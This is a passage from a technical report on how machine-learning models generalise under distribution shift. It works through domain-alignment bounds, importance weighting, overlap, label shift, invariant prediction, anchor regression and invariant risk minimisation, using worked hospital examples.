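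The source and target error rates of every model that uses only the new feature therefore add up to 100%. A model with no source errors is wrong about every target patient. The bound still holds, since 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, but the two terms that developers can estimate are both zero.

The potassium example loses information because g maps different inputs to the same feature. Johansson and colleagues give an example where only luck determines whether a network keeps the right feature. Two measurements each range from −1 to 1, and patients are sick exactly when the second is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each measurement alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. A network that keeps only the second makes no errors in the target, while one that keeps only the first is wrong about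 every target patient. The training objective is zero for both networks, so nothing in the source labels or target inputs favours the right one.

In both examples, covariate shift holds for the original inputs but not for the features. Johansson and colleagues note that, in general, covariate shift in the inputs also holds for the features only if g is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the features. An invertible g discards no information, but it can't create overlap between the domains where there was none.

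Zhao and colleagues derive another bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. This term is zero under covariate shift, so they conclude that matching the input distributions and achieving a small source error is enough for a small target error. This conclusion holds only if the true rule belongs to the model class. Otherwise, the thermometer hospitals would be a counterexample, because a model can make no source errors there and still be wrong about every target patient.

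### When the label frequencies differ

If a disease is more common in one domain than the other, a model that uses aligned features must make errors in at least one domain. Suppose that 10% of patients are sick at the source hospital and 50% at the target hospital. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any model that uses them flags the same share of patients at both. If it flags 10%, it misses sick patients who make up at least 40% of all patients at the target. If it flags 50%, it wrongly flags at least 40% of all patients at the source. Whatever share it flags, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40%.

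Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers partly aligned features:

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) )²

The bound applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With perfectly aligned features and the frequencies above, the formula gives about 7%, much weaker than the 40% from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight. In the potassium example, half of the patients at each hospital are safe, so the bound is zero, but the actual sum is 100%. So alignment can fail even when label frequencies are equal. Using a separate feature network for each domain doesn't avoid the lower bound.

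Features can instead be aligned separately for each label, so that sick source patients resemble sick target patients and likewise for the healthy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) shows that this can also discard useful information. Suppose the risk of a disease depends on age in the same way at two hospitals, but one has older patients. Its sick patients will then usually be older too. Making the sick look alike at both hospitals means discarding age, even though a model could correctly use it at both. The method also requires target labels, or guesses at them.

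Zhao and colleagues trained a DANN on pairs drawn from three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the digits occur with different frequencies. In all four pairings, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits their lower bound, but the datasets also differ in how the digits look, so the experiment doesn't establish that the different label frequencies caused it.

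Johansson and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They used MNIST as both source and target, but removed more and more digits from the target. The source still covered everything in the target, so ordinary training should have been enough. The DANN became steadily worse as they removed digits. With MNIST-M as the target, the DANN helped when the label frequencies differed slightly, but as the difference grew, it eventually did no better than ordinary training.

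They then kept the DANN's features and retrained only the final classifier on target labels. The resulting network was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on the target. The features therefore kept most of the information needed to recognise the target digits, and the main problem was that the source classifier mapped those features to the wrong digits. Developers could not have discovered this without target labels.

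Johansson and colleagues conclude that requiring identical distributions is too strict. Their alternative bound penalises only the regions where the target is denser than the source and the source density falls below a chosen threshold. Elsewhere it reweights source errors to match the target. The penalty can be zero even for two very different distributions if the source covers the target well. The bound also has a term for the information that the features lose in the target beyond what they lose in the source. This term is zero if the feature map g is invertible, but otherwise developers cannot observe it.

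## What does a bounded density ratio buy?

Under covariate shift and overlap, developers can estimate the target risk without measuring a distance between the domains or assuming a small joint error. They do this by counting some source cases more than others. The weight of an input x is its density ratio, w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), where p_S(x) and p_T(x) are its probabilities in the source and the target. If L is the loss and E_S is an average over the source, then

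R_T(h) = E_S[ w(x) · L(h(x), y) ]

Suppose children are 10% of source patients and 40% of target patients, and the hospitals are otherwise alike. A model errs on 5% of adults and 20% of children, so its source risk is 6.5% and its target risk is 11%. Each adult has a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and each child a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the weighted source average is 0.9 × 2/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 4 × 20%, which is also 11%.

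The formula works because the source average already multiplies each input's loss by p_S(x), and p_S(x) × w(x) = p_T(x). It requires covariate shift so that a model's average loss on a given chart is the same at both hospitals, and overlap because no weight can make up for patients who never appear in the source.

### How much is a weighted case worth?

The weighted error is correct on average, but it is noisier than an ordinary test result. If the source sample happens to include a few unusually difficult children, each of them counts four times. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, limit this noise. Write R̂_w(h) for the weighted error on m source cases, M for the largest possible weight and d₂ for the average squared weight in the source, known as the second moment. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

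R_T(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M ln(1/δ) / 3m + √( 2 d₂ ln(1/δ) / m )

In the example, M is 4 and d₂ is 0.9 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 4² = 2. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to weighted losses, but it multiplies the usual margin by M, which gives 5.4 points. The difference is larger when big weights are rare. If the largest weight were 100 and d₂ were still 2, Hoeffding's margin would be 136 points and the margin based on d₂ would be 5.5.

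No better proof could remove the second moment from the bound. Cortes and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, if the class includes a model that is always wrong, some model's weighted error differs from its target risk by at least √((d₂ − 1)/4m) with fixed positive probability.

Practitioners often express the same loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals m if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single case has all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) explains that the effective sample size is approximately m/d₂. The 10,000 source cases in the example therefore give about as much precision as 5,000 target cases.

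### When the ratio has no upper limit

A bounded density ratio is a stronger condition than it may seem, because even nearly identical distributions can fail to meet it. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, gives the example of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. The ratio of their densities grows without limit for extreme inputs, but its second moment is only 1.0025 because such inputs are very rare in both distributions.

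Cortes and colleagues therefore prove a bound that requires only a finite second moment. Its margin shrinks more slowly as the sample grows, so halving it takes more than six times as many cases, rather than four times as many. With simple cut-off rules, a second moment of 2 and 10,000 cases, the margin is about 30 percentage points.

Even the density ratio's second moment can be infinite when overlap holds. With normal distributions, this happens if the source's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained weighted classifiers on mixtures of normal distributions. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, the classifiers learned quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, their error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases, because a few extreme cases with huge weights determined which classifier was selected.

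A common remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases it by undercounting the patients whom the source underrepresents. In the same experiments, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Grouping cases with similar weights and giving each case its group's average weight worked better.

### Small shifts in 100 measurements

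Suppose each patient has 100 independent measurements, each normally distributed in the source with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the target, every mean is 0.5 higher. For one measurement, Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula for normal distributions gives the density ratio a second moment of e^0.25, or about 1.28. Because the measurements are independent, their second moments multiply, giving e^25, or about 72 billion, for all 100.

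| Measurements | Second moment | A million source cases divided by it | Error of the best domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 779,000 | 40% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 82,000 | 21% |
| 20 | 148 | 6,700 | 13% |
| 40 | 22,000 | 45 | 6% |
| 100 | 72 billion | less than 1 | 0.6% |

No single measurement differs much between the two hospitals, and someone who saw only one measurement per patient would guess the wrong hospital for 40% of patients. But they could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the average of all 100, so patients typical of the target are extremely rare in the source.

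An effective sample size can't be less than 1, so m/d₂ is a poor approximation in the last row. Calculated directly from the weights, the effective sample size is typically about a dozen. The weights average 1, so the expected sum of a million of them is a million, but in a typical sample they add up to only about half that, and the largest single weight is around 115,000. The missing half comes from patients so unusual that most samples of a million don't include any. If the model errs equally often on all kinds of patients, its weighted error will therefore usually be about half its true target risk, even though the estimate is correct on average over all samples. Dividing by the actual sum of the weights corrects this, but the result still depends on a few patients.

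Some purposes need fewer than 72 billion cases. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the variance of the weights often exaggerates the sample size required. A better guide is e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source. In the example D is 12.5, which gives about 270,000 cases. This figure is rough because the theorem leaves a margin that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies. Here the logarithm's standard deviation is 5, which corresponds to a factor of about 150 in either direction.

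The lower figure also applies only to absolute accuracy. Suppose a model is right about every target patient except the 5% who least resemble the source. Only one source patient in 66 billion is that extreme, so a sample of any realistic size would give an estimated target risk of zero. That estimate is off by only 5 percentage points, but it misses the model's entire error. For accuracy relative to the size of a rare error, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target in D with the target patients on whom the error occurs, which in this example raises the required sample to about 160 billion.

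### Why more measurements make overlap less likely

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. They compare treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to source and target. Suppose developers pool equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, a source and a target, and every chart has between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming from the target, so the density ratio is between 1/9 and 9. If the charts have p uncorrelated measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the hospitals' means, averaged across measurements, is at most 2.67/√p. This is 0.27 for 100 measurements and 0.027 for 10,000.

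If developers dropped patients whose ratios are too extreme and made a promise only about the rest, they would exclude almost everyone at the target hospital in the 100-measurement example. A bound from D'Amour and colleagues implies that at most 6% of the pooled patients in that example have a ratio between 1/9 and 9.

D'Amour and colleagues also describe a tension between overlap and the assumption that the data include every relevant factor, and the same tension affects covariate shift. If two hospitals use different monitors, adding the monitor's model to the chart makes it more plausible that identical charts imply the same risk of sepsis. But the monitor's model also identifies the hospital, so the two hospitals no longer have any charts in common.

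The limits are looser if the measurements are highly correlated, since 100 measurements that reflect the same underlying condition behave more like one. Overlap is also easier to achieve if the hospitals differ in only a few characteristics. For example, if they have different age distributions but patients of the same age are alike at both, overlap in age guarantees overlap in the whole chart.

### Estimating the weights and training with them

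Cortes and colleagues assume that developers know the density ratio. In practice developers have to estimate it, and *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* describes this as no easier than estimating a probability density. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that the obvious method, estimating the source and target densities separately and dividing one by the other, tends to perform poorly.

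Developers can also estimate w with a domain classifier that outputs probabilities. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, w is the probability that a chart came from the target divided by the probability that it came from the source. Large weights are sensitive to errors in these probabilities. A chart with a 99.9% chance of coming from the target has a weight of 999, but at 99.99% the weight is 9,999. The earlier result of Ben-David and Urner shows that the difficulty can be severe even when no weight exceeds 2.

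Weights matter less for training than for testing. Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that a learner doesn't need them if its class contains the true label probabilities and it trains by maximum likelihood. The true probabilities minimise the expected loss for every input, so the same model is best whatever the distribution of inputs. Tian credits the original analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Weights change which model is best when no model in the class is right about everyone and the learner has to trade errors on some patients for errors on others. This is why reweighting and ordinary training gave opposite answers in the care-home example.

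If a large neural network fits every training case with zero loss, its weighted loss is also zero, whatever the weights. The weights then don't favour one such network over another, although they can still affect the result if training stops early or penalises large coefficients. Weighting works as before on held-out cases, where the network does make errors.

Breitholtz and Johansson judge the bound of Cortes and colleagues, which holds for every model in a class, intractable to compute for neural networks. They use a weighted PAC-Bayes bound instead, which covers the average error of randomly perturbed copies of a network.

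### Is overlap needed on every feature?

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) uses overlap without weighting the training examples. In its basic setting, a single rule gives the true labels in both domains, the model class contains that rule, and the learner picks any model that makes no training errors. Let r be the smallest value of P_S(E)/P_T(E) over all sets of inputs E with target probability at least ε. A model that is wrong on a fraction ε of the target must then be wrong on at least rε of the source, so a large enough training sample will reveal its errors. The learner needs roughly 1/r times the usual number of source examples.

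This condition can hold even when the density ratio is infinite. Suppose newborns make up 1% of the target and never appear in the source, and the other patients are alike at both hospitals. For ε = 5%, r is 0.81, so guaranteeing at most 5% error takes only about a quarter more cases than usual. Guaranteeing less than 1% error is impossible, because the model might be wrong about every newborn.

In the 100-measurement example, the condition by itself doesn't help. For ε = 5%, r is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would multiply the required sample by more than 3 billion. But Aaronson and colleagues prove that overlap matters only for the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses. If each rule uses two measurements, at most four matter. For four measurements, r is 0.08, so the learner needs about 12 times the usual sample. The other 96 measurements can shift in any way. The learner doesn't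 have to know in advance which features matter, and the sample needed to find them grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

Overlap on the true rule's features alone would not be enough. Suppose all the source scans come from one brand of scanner and all the target scans from another. A rule that gives the correct diagnosis for the first brand and the opposite diagnosis for the second makes no errors in the source and is wrong about every target patient. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the rule uses the scanner brand and the hospitals have no brand in common.

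Developers can see which features their model uses and check overlap on them using unlabelled target data, but they can't do this for the true rule unless they know which features it uses. If the disease depends on a feature that was constant in the source data, the model may ignore that feature and still pass every overlap check.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when labels are noisy. Let opt be the lowest source risk in the class. The bound then becomes

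R_T(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε

In the earlier noisy-label example, opt is 10% and λ is 20%. Ignoring ε, the bound is 30% when the relevant features have identical distributions and more than 350% when r is 0.08.

The choice of features is another assumption. A rule that uses only heart size is simple when heart size is a feature, but it depends on thousands of pixels when the input is a scan. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that use a few weighted sums of the inputs. For the broad family of such rules that they analyse, the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than to the logarithm of that number.

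They also trained logistic regressions on 2024 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested them in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 data columns each model used. With about 100 columns, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on high and low earners, was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% in California but 77.3% in Texas, a drop that testing only in California would not have revealed.

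Aaronson and colleagues call this an association between sparsity and performance because they compared the states one column at a time and didn't know which features the true rule uses. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using fewer features from that of relying less on each one.

### When only the label frequencies change

Label shift avoids most of these difficulties. If sick patients' charts have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients' charts, the weight depends only on the label, so w(y) = p_T(y) / p_S(y). In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1% of source patients and 10% of target patients, each sick source patient has a weight of 10 and each healthy one 0.91. The second moment of the weights is 1.8, whether the chart has one measurement or 10,000. The density ratio of the charts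 can't exceed 10 either, because each chart's probability is a mixture of its probabilities among sick and healthy patients.

Developers can estimate the new label frequencies from the model's own outputs. The model in that example flags 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, which developers can measure on held-out source data. If a share p of target patients is sick, the share q that the model flags there is

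q = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p)

If the model flags 12.5% of target patients, p must be 10%. Combining p with the error rate for each label gives the same target risk as before, 6.5%, without any target labels. With more than two labels, developers solve a system of equations that uses how often the model predicts each label for each true label.

The model must flag sick and healthy patients at different rates, but it doesn't have to be accurate. With 1,000 target patients, chance variation in q gives the 10% estimate a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. If the model flagged 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the margin would be about 25 points.

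The method fails if the disease looks different at the new hospital. Suppose the monitors there produce readings that cause the model to flag only 50% of sick patients. It then flags 9.5% of all target patients, and the equation gives a prevalence of 6% instead of the true 10%. The estimated target risk is 5.9%, but the actual risk is 9.5%.

The developers could not detect this mistake from the flagged share alone, because any share between 5% and 80% is consistent with some prevalence. If the model outputs a risk score, they can run a stricter check. Under label shift, the distribution of target scores must be a mixture of the source distributions for sick and healthy patients. A poor match shows that something other than prevalence has changed, but a good match doesn't rule this out. When the new monitors make a sick patient look healthy, that patient gets a healthy patient's score, so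 the target scores can still fit the mixture.

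## What does an assumption of invariance buy?

Reweighting requires at least some inputs from the target domain. Developers who have data from several source hospitals but none from the target hospital can instead look for a relation between features and label that is the same at every source, and assume that it also holds at the target. This assumption is called invariance, and the main argument for it comes from causality.

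### Predicting from causes

Suppose a model predicts lung capacity from age, smoking history and inhaler dose. Age and smoking affect lung capacity, while doctors choose the dose based on it. If another hospital prescribes inhalers more freely, patients on a given dose will tend to have healthier lungs there, and a model that relies on the dose will make larger errors. But age and smoking should still affect lungs in the same way.

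Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, build a method on this property. They assume that there is a set S* of features, with coefficients b, such that in every domain

Y = μ + b·X + noise

The coefficients are zero for features outside S*. The noise has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the features in S*, but the features can have any distribution. A model that predicts μ + b·X has an error equal to the noise, so its mean squared error is the same in every domain and its shift gap is zero. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of the label form such a set if the domains differ only through interventions, however strong, on variables other than the label.

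Developers usually don't know which features are causes, so the method tests every subset. For each one, it checks whether a regression on those features has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors at all the source hospitals. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the features that all the surviving subsets share. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most δ, then the returned set Ŝ satisfies

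P( Ŝ ⊆ S* ) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds because S* passes the test with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it passes, every feature shared by all the passing subsets is in S*. The number of subsets tested doesn't matter, because the guarantee requires only that S* passes.

Age, smoking and dose have eight subsets. If only the subset containing age and smoking passes the test, the method returns both features. If the hospitals are so similar that the empty subset also passes, the method returns nothing, which satisfies the guarantee trivially. It also returns nothing when there is only one hospital, because there is nothing to compare. With 30 features, an exhaustive search would take more than a billion tests.

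The theorem limits false inclusions but does not limit the error of a model built on the returned features. If the method returns smoking but misses age, a model that uses smoking alone will overestimate lung capacity at a hospital with older patients. Peters and colleagues note that an incomplete set of causes may not be invariant.

The causal argument also assumes there are no interventions on the label. If the next hospital measures lung capacity with a different device, or if an unrecorded cause such as air pollution is worse there, the noise changes and the error is no longer guaranteed to stay constant.

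### Shifts of limited size

A model that uses only causes is safe against enormous shifts in the other variables, but it gives up useful information. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, illustrate the cost with a small model, to which a medical story can be added. X is a drug dose, Y is the length of a hospital stay, and H is the severity of the illness, which nobody records. All are measured relative to their averages:

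X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise

A is +1 at one training hospital and −1 at the other, because their dosing policies differ. H and both noise terms each have variance 1. The causal coefficient of dose is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67, because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness.

Anchor regression is a compromise between ordinary regression and using the causal coefficient. It splits the squared error into a part from each hospital's average error and a part from variation within hospitals, then multiplies the first part by a factor γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and in this example a very large γ gives the causal coefficient. With γ = 5, the coefficient is 1.29. The table gives the mean squared error at a new hospital whose doses are all shifted by a fixed amount.

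| Shift in dose | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised training error equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. In this example, the set contains every shift in dose up to √γ times the size of those in training. For γ = 5, the limit is 2.24 and the largest mean squared error is 4.4. Apart from sampling error in the estimate, this is the exact worst case, not just an upper bound.

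The theorem requires a linear model and covers only shifts in the directions in which the training hospitals already differ, which here means dosing. If the new hospital's patients are instead one unit sicker, the mean squared error is 5.0 for ordinary regression, 7.0 for anchor regression and 9.0 for the causal coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar case in which the causal coefficient does worse than the alternatives at every shift size. If the training hospitals had also differed in severity, anchor regression would have protected against the shift to sicker patients. Developers also have to choose γ, which requires some idea of how large the next shift will be.

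### Learning the invariant features

These methods need features that could plausibly be causes. A single pixel of a scan doesn't cause a disease, although something visible in the scan might. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore proposes to learn the features. A network Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w predicts the label from them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses both to

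minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over the source domains e,
subject to: w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every source domain

With the usual losses, the constraint means that patients with the same features have the same average label at every source hospital where those features occur. In the report's terms, there is no concept shift between the sources once Φ replaces the inputs.

Suppose half of the patients at each hospital are sick, and two yes-or-no features, A and B, each predict whether a patient is sick, with independent errors. A is correct 75% of the time at every hospital. B is correct 90% of the time at the first training hospital, 80% at the second and 10% at a new one.

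| Accuracy | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Training average | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow B | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that predicts from B alone, because B is more often right when the two features disagree. IRM rules out B because, among patients for whom B is positive, 90% are sick at one hospital and 80% at the other, so no single classifier on B is best at both. Every way of combining A and B fails for the same reason. Only predicting from A alone and ignoring both features satisfy the constraint, and predicting from A has the lower risk. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, work through these numbers as an abstract version of Colored-MNIST, the test problem from the IRM paper, in which A is the shape of a handwritten digit and B is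 its colour.

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) describes a guarantee that assumes nothing about how the hospitals are related. It requires a learner to do nearly as well on the target as the worst model that had a low error on every source. If "low" means at most 25%, following A and following B both qualify, so this guarantees only an error of at most about 90% at the new hospital. Assuming that the relation between A and the label is invariant lowers that bound to 25%.

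The constraint can only reject features whose relation to the label varies in training. If B had agreed with the label 85% of the time at both training hospitals, IRM would have used it. The constraint can also reject features that doctors would consider stable. IRM would discard the symptom in the earlier label-shift example because its relation to the disease changed with prevalence, even though correcting for prevalence would have made it usable.

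An invariant relation doesn't guarantee an invariant error either. Suppose a blood test is equally reliable everywhere when it gives a result, but is inconclusive more often at some hospitals. The label has the same relation to the test result at every hospital, but a model based on the test makes more errors where more tests are inconclusive. Kamath and colleagues construct a similar example with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the other's loss varies between 0.455 and 0.50. If all the training domains favour the second, IRM selects it, even though its worst-case loss is higher. The difference is small in this example, but the IRM objective doesn't limit it in general.

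### How many hospitals expose an unstable feature?

In the two-feature example, two hospitals were enough to show that B was unstable. With more unstable features, their changes between hospitals can cancel out. Suppose there are two unstable measurements and one stable one, each with a standard deviation of 1 among sick patients and among healthy patients. On the stable measurement, sick patients average +1 and healthy patients −1 at every hospital. Sick patients' averages on the unstable measurements are as follows, and healthy patients' averages have the opposite signs.

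| Average among sick patients | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unstable measurement | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Second unstable measurement | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Their sum | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Both unstable measurements change between the training hospitals, but the distribution of their sum is the same at both hospitals among the sick and among the healthy. The sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and because it also helps predict the label, IRM selects a model that uses both the sum and the stable measurement. That model errs on about 1% of patients at the training hospitals and 80% at the new one. A model that uses only the stable measurement errs on 16% at every hospital.

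Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this is a general problem. In their model, the label determines the average of some stable and some unstable features, all normally distributed, and the input is a function of these features. They assume unlimited data from each of E training domains. If the input is a linear function of the features, and d is the number of unstable ones, then, leaving aside coincidences in the numbers:

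- If E > d, every useful linear solution that satisfies the constraint relies only on stable features.
- If E ≤ d, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower training risk than the best stable predictor.

To satisfy the constraint, a combination of unstable features must have the same relation to the label in every domain. This gives one equation for each domain and one unknown for each feature, so a solution exists if there are at least as many features as domains. A third hospital with averages of 3 and 1 would rule out the sum above, because the sum there would be 4, and no other combination would match at all three hospitals.

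A model with 100 unstable features would therefore need data from at least 101 hospitals. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, an earlier theorem in the IRM paper requires more, roughly n − r + n/r domains for n inputs and r learned features. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, that is 1,090 domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that when there are no more training domains than unstable features (E ≤ d), a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the stable predictor in every training domain where those features are informative enough.

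These counts apply to linear models. For non-linear ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has almost no penalty in training but still fails. It uses only stable features for inputs that resemble those of some training hospital, and matches an ordinarily trained predictor on all others. With 100 unstable features, one version differs from the best stable predictor on at most about four in a million training cases. At a hospital sufficiently different from all the training ones, nearly every patient is unlike those seen in training, so the predictor does no better than an ordinarily trained one. If the unstable features are also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

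This theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that a network would learn it. A predictor that changes its behaviour just outside the training data may be harder to learn than one that ignores unstable features throughout. But the IRM objective does not favour the simpler predictor, so a guarantee would have to rely on some property of the network or the training procedure. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training domains cover the full range of possible domains, IRM can be expected to generalise, but so can ordinary training.

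### The version that people use

The IRM constraint is hard to impose on a neural network because each candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in every domain. Developers instead use an approximation called IRMv1, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty depends on how much the loss in each domain would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If the penalty is zero, no rescaling would reduce the loss in any domain.

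This condition is weaker than invariance, as Kamath and colleagues show with a modified version of the two-feature example. In their version, feature A agrees with the label 90% of the time at every hospital. Feature B agrees 80% of the time at one training hospital, 75% at the other, and 10% at the new hospital. Labels are +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Loss | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New hospital |
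|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on B even more than ordinary training does. When A and B are both positive, its output is 0.96, while the true average label is 0.95 at the first hospital and 0.93 at the second. When only A is positive, its output is 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The outputs are too high for the first group and too low for the second, but scaling them all up or down would help one group and hurt the other by the same amount, so the penalty is zero.

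Adding more training hospitals doesn't solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 picks the same predictor however many there are, as long as B agrees with the label more than 72% of the time at each one. The problem affects only the model's confidence, however, because all three predictors in the table follow A when they have to answer yes or no. Each therefore has an error rate of 10% at every hospital.

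Neural networks did somewhat better than this calculation suggests. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss on the coloured digits that correspond to the altered example, and that IRMv1 was clearly better on the original version of the problem. But IRMv1's results depended on the training settings, and when the researchers chose these using only the training domains, the resulting network had a higher test loss than a constant prediction of zero. The original IRM researchers had chosen settings partly by accuracy in the test domain, which developers can't do without target labels.

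Sampling error is a further problem because exact invariance never holds in a finite sample. Suppose feature A agrees with the label 75% of the time at each of three hospitals, while feature B agrees 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. With these exact figures, IRM finds A. Kamath and colleagues then changed each figure by half a percentage point or less, an error expected with about 7,500 patients per hospital. With a very large penalty, the practical method then ignored both features. A moderate penalty can tolerate such errors, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its size.

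### Will the invariance hold at the next hospital?

Even a perfect method can only find relations that are invariant across the training domains. Kamath and colleagues examine when these relations must also hold in other domains. They suppose that a few numbers describe each domain, such as how often a hospital uses a certain test, and that the distribution of patients depends on these numbers. Even if the distribution changes continuously with these numbers, an invariant relation may not hold in other domains. In their example, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each domain, and developers have data for every value below ¼. A relation that is invariant over that whole range does not hold above ¼.

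If the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values and the distribution is an analytic function of the numbers, almost any two training domains are enough for IRM. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, is one whose values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Two hospitals were enough in the two-feature example because it has this property. But an expert would find it hard to tell whether real hospitals differ in this way, since a change of policy or equipment can alter the data abruptly.

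Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the required assumption as a number. For each feature, they measure its variation, the largest difference between any two domains in the distribution of the feature among cases with the same label. They then assume that there is an expansion function s such that

variation over all domains ≤ s( variation over the training domains )

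As *HYPO* (2024) restates the definition, s must be increasing, s(x) must be at least x, and s(x) must approach 0 as x does. The inequality must hold for every informative feature, meaning one that separates the labels by at least some threshold in the training domains. Ye and colleagues call the problem learnable if such a function exists, and they use s to bound the error in new domains.

In the original two-feature example, A does not vary. Among sick patients, B is positive 90% of the time at one training hospital and 80% at the other, so its training variation is 0.1. At the new hospital it is positive only 10% of the time, so its variation over all three is 0.8. An expansion function must therefore have s(0.1) ≥ 0.8. If B had agreed with the label 85% of the time at both training hospitals, its training variation would be 0. Since s(0) = 0, no expansion function would allow B to vary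 at the new hospital, so the problem would not be learnable. Raising the threshold to exclude B would also exclude A, which is less informative in training.

The assumption therefore rules out any informative feature that is stable in training and unstable elsewhere. This is the claim developers would most like to check, but the training data can't confirm it. The limit on variation elsewhere also depends on the shape of s. Both s(x) = 8x and s(x) = 2.53√x give 0.8 when x is 0.1, but if a model's features have a training variation of 0.02, the first function limits their variation elsewhere to 0.16 and the second to 0.36. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) note in *Credal Learning Theory* that Ye and colleagues acknowledge that s is hard to estimate in practice.

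The theory has a more modest use in choosing between models. Ye and colleagues derive a selection criterion from it and report that it clearly outperformed the usual ones on benchmark datasets. The criterion only has to rank the candidates, so it can be useful even when nobody knows s well enough to calculate a bound.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared domain-generalisation methods on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several domains. Kamath and colleagues report that, in this comparison, ordinary training achieved state-of-the-art results when it used current networks and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. According to Dwork and colleagues, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) later found that carefully tuned versions of ordinary training can be highly competitive with specialised methods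 on standard benchmarks.

The result also holds for medical images. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* (2021), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested eight domain-generalisation methods on medical images and on clinical time series, such as repeated measurements of a patient's vital signs. On real medical images, none of the methods significantly outperformed ordinary training in new domains.

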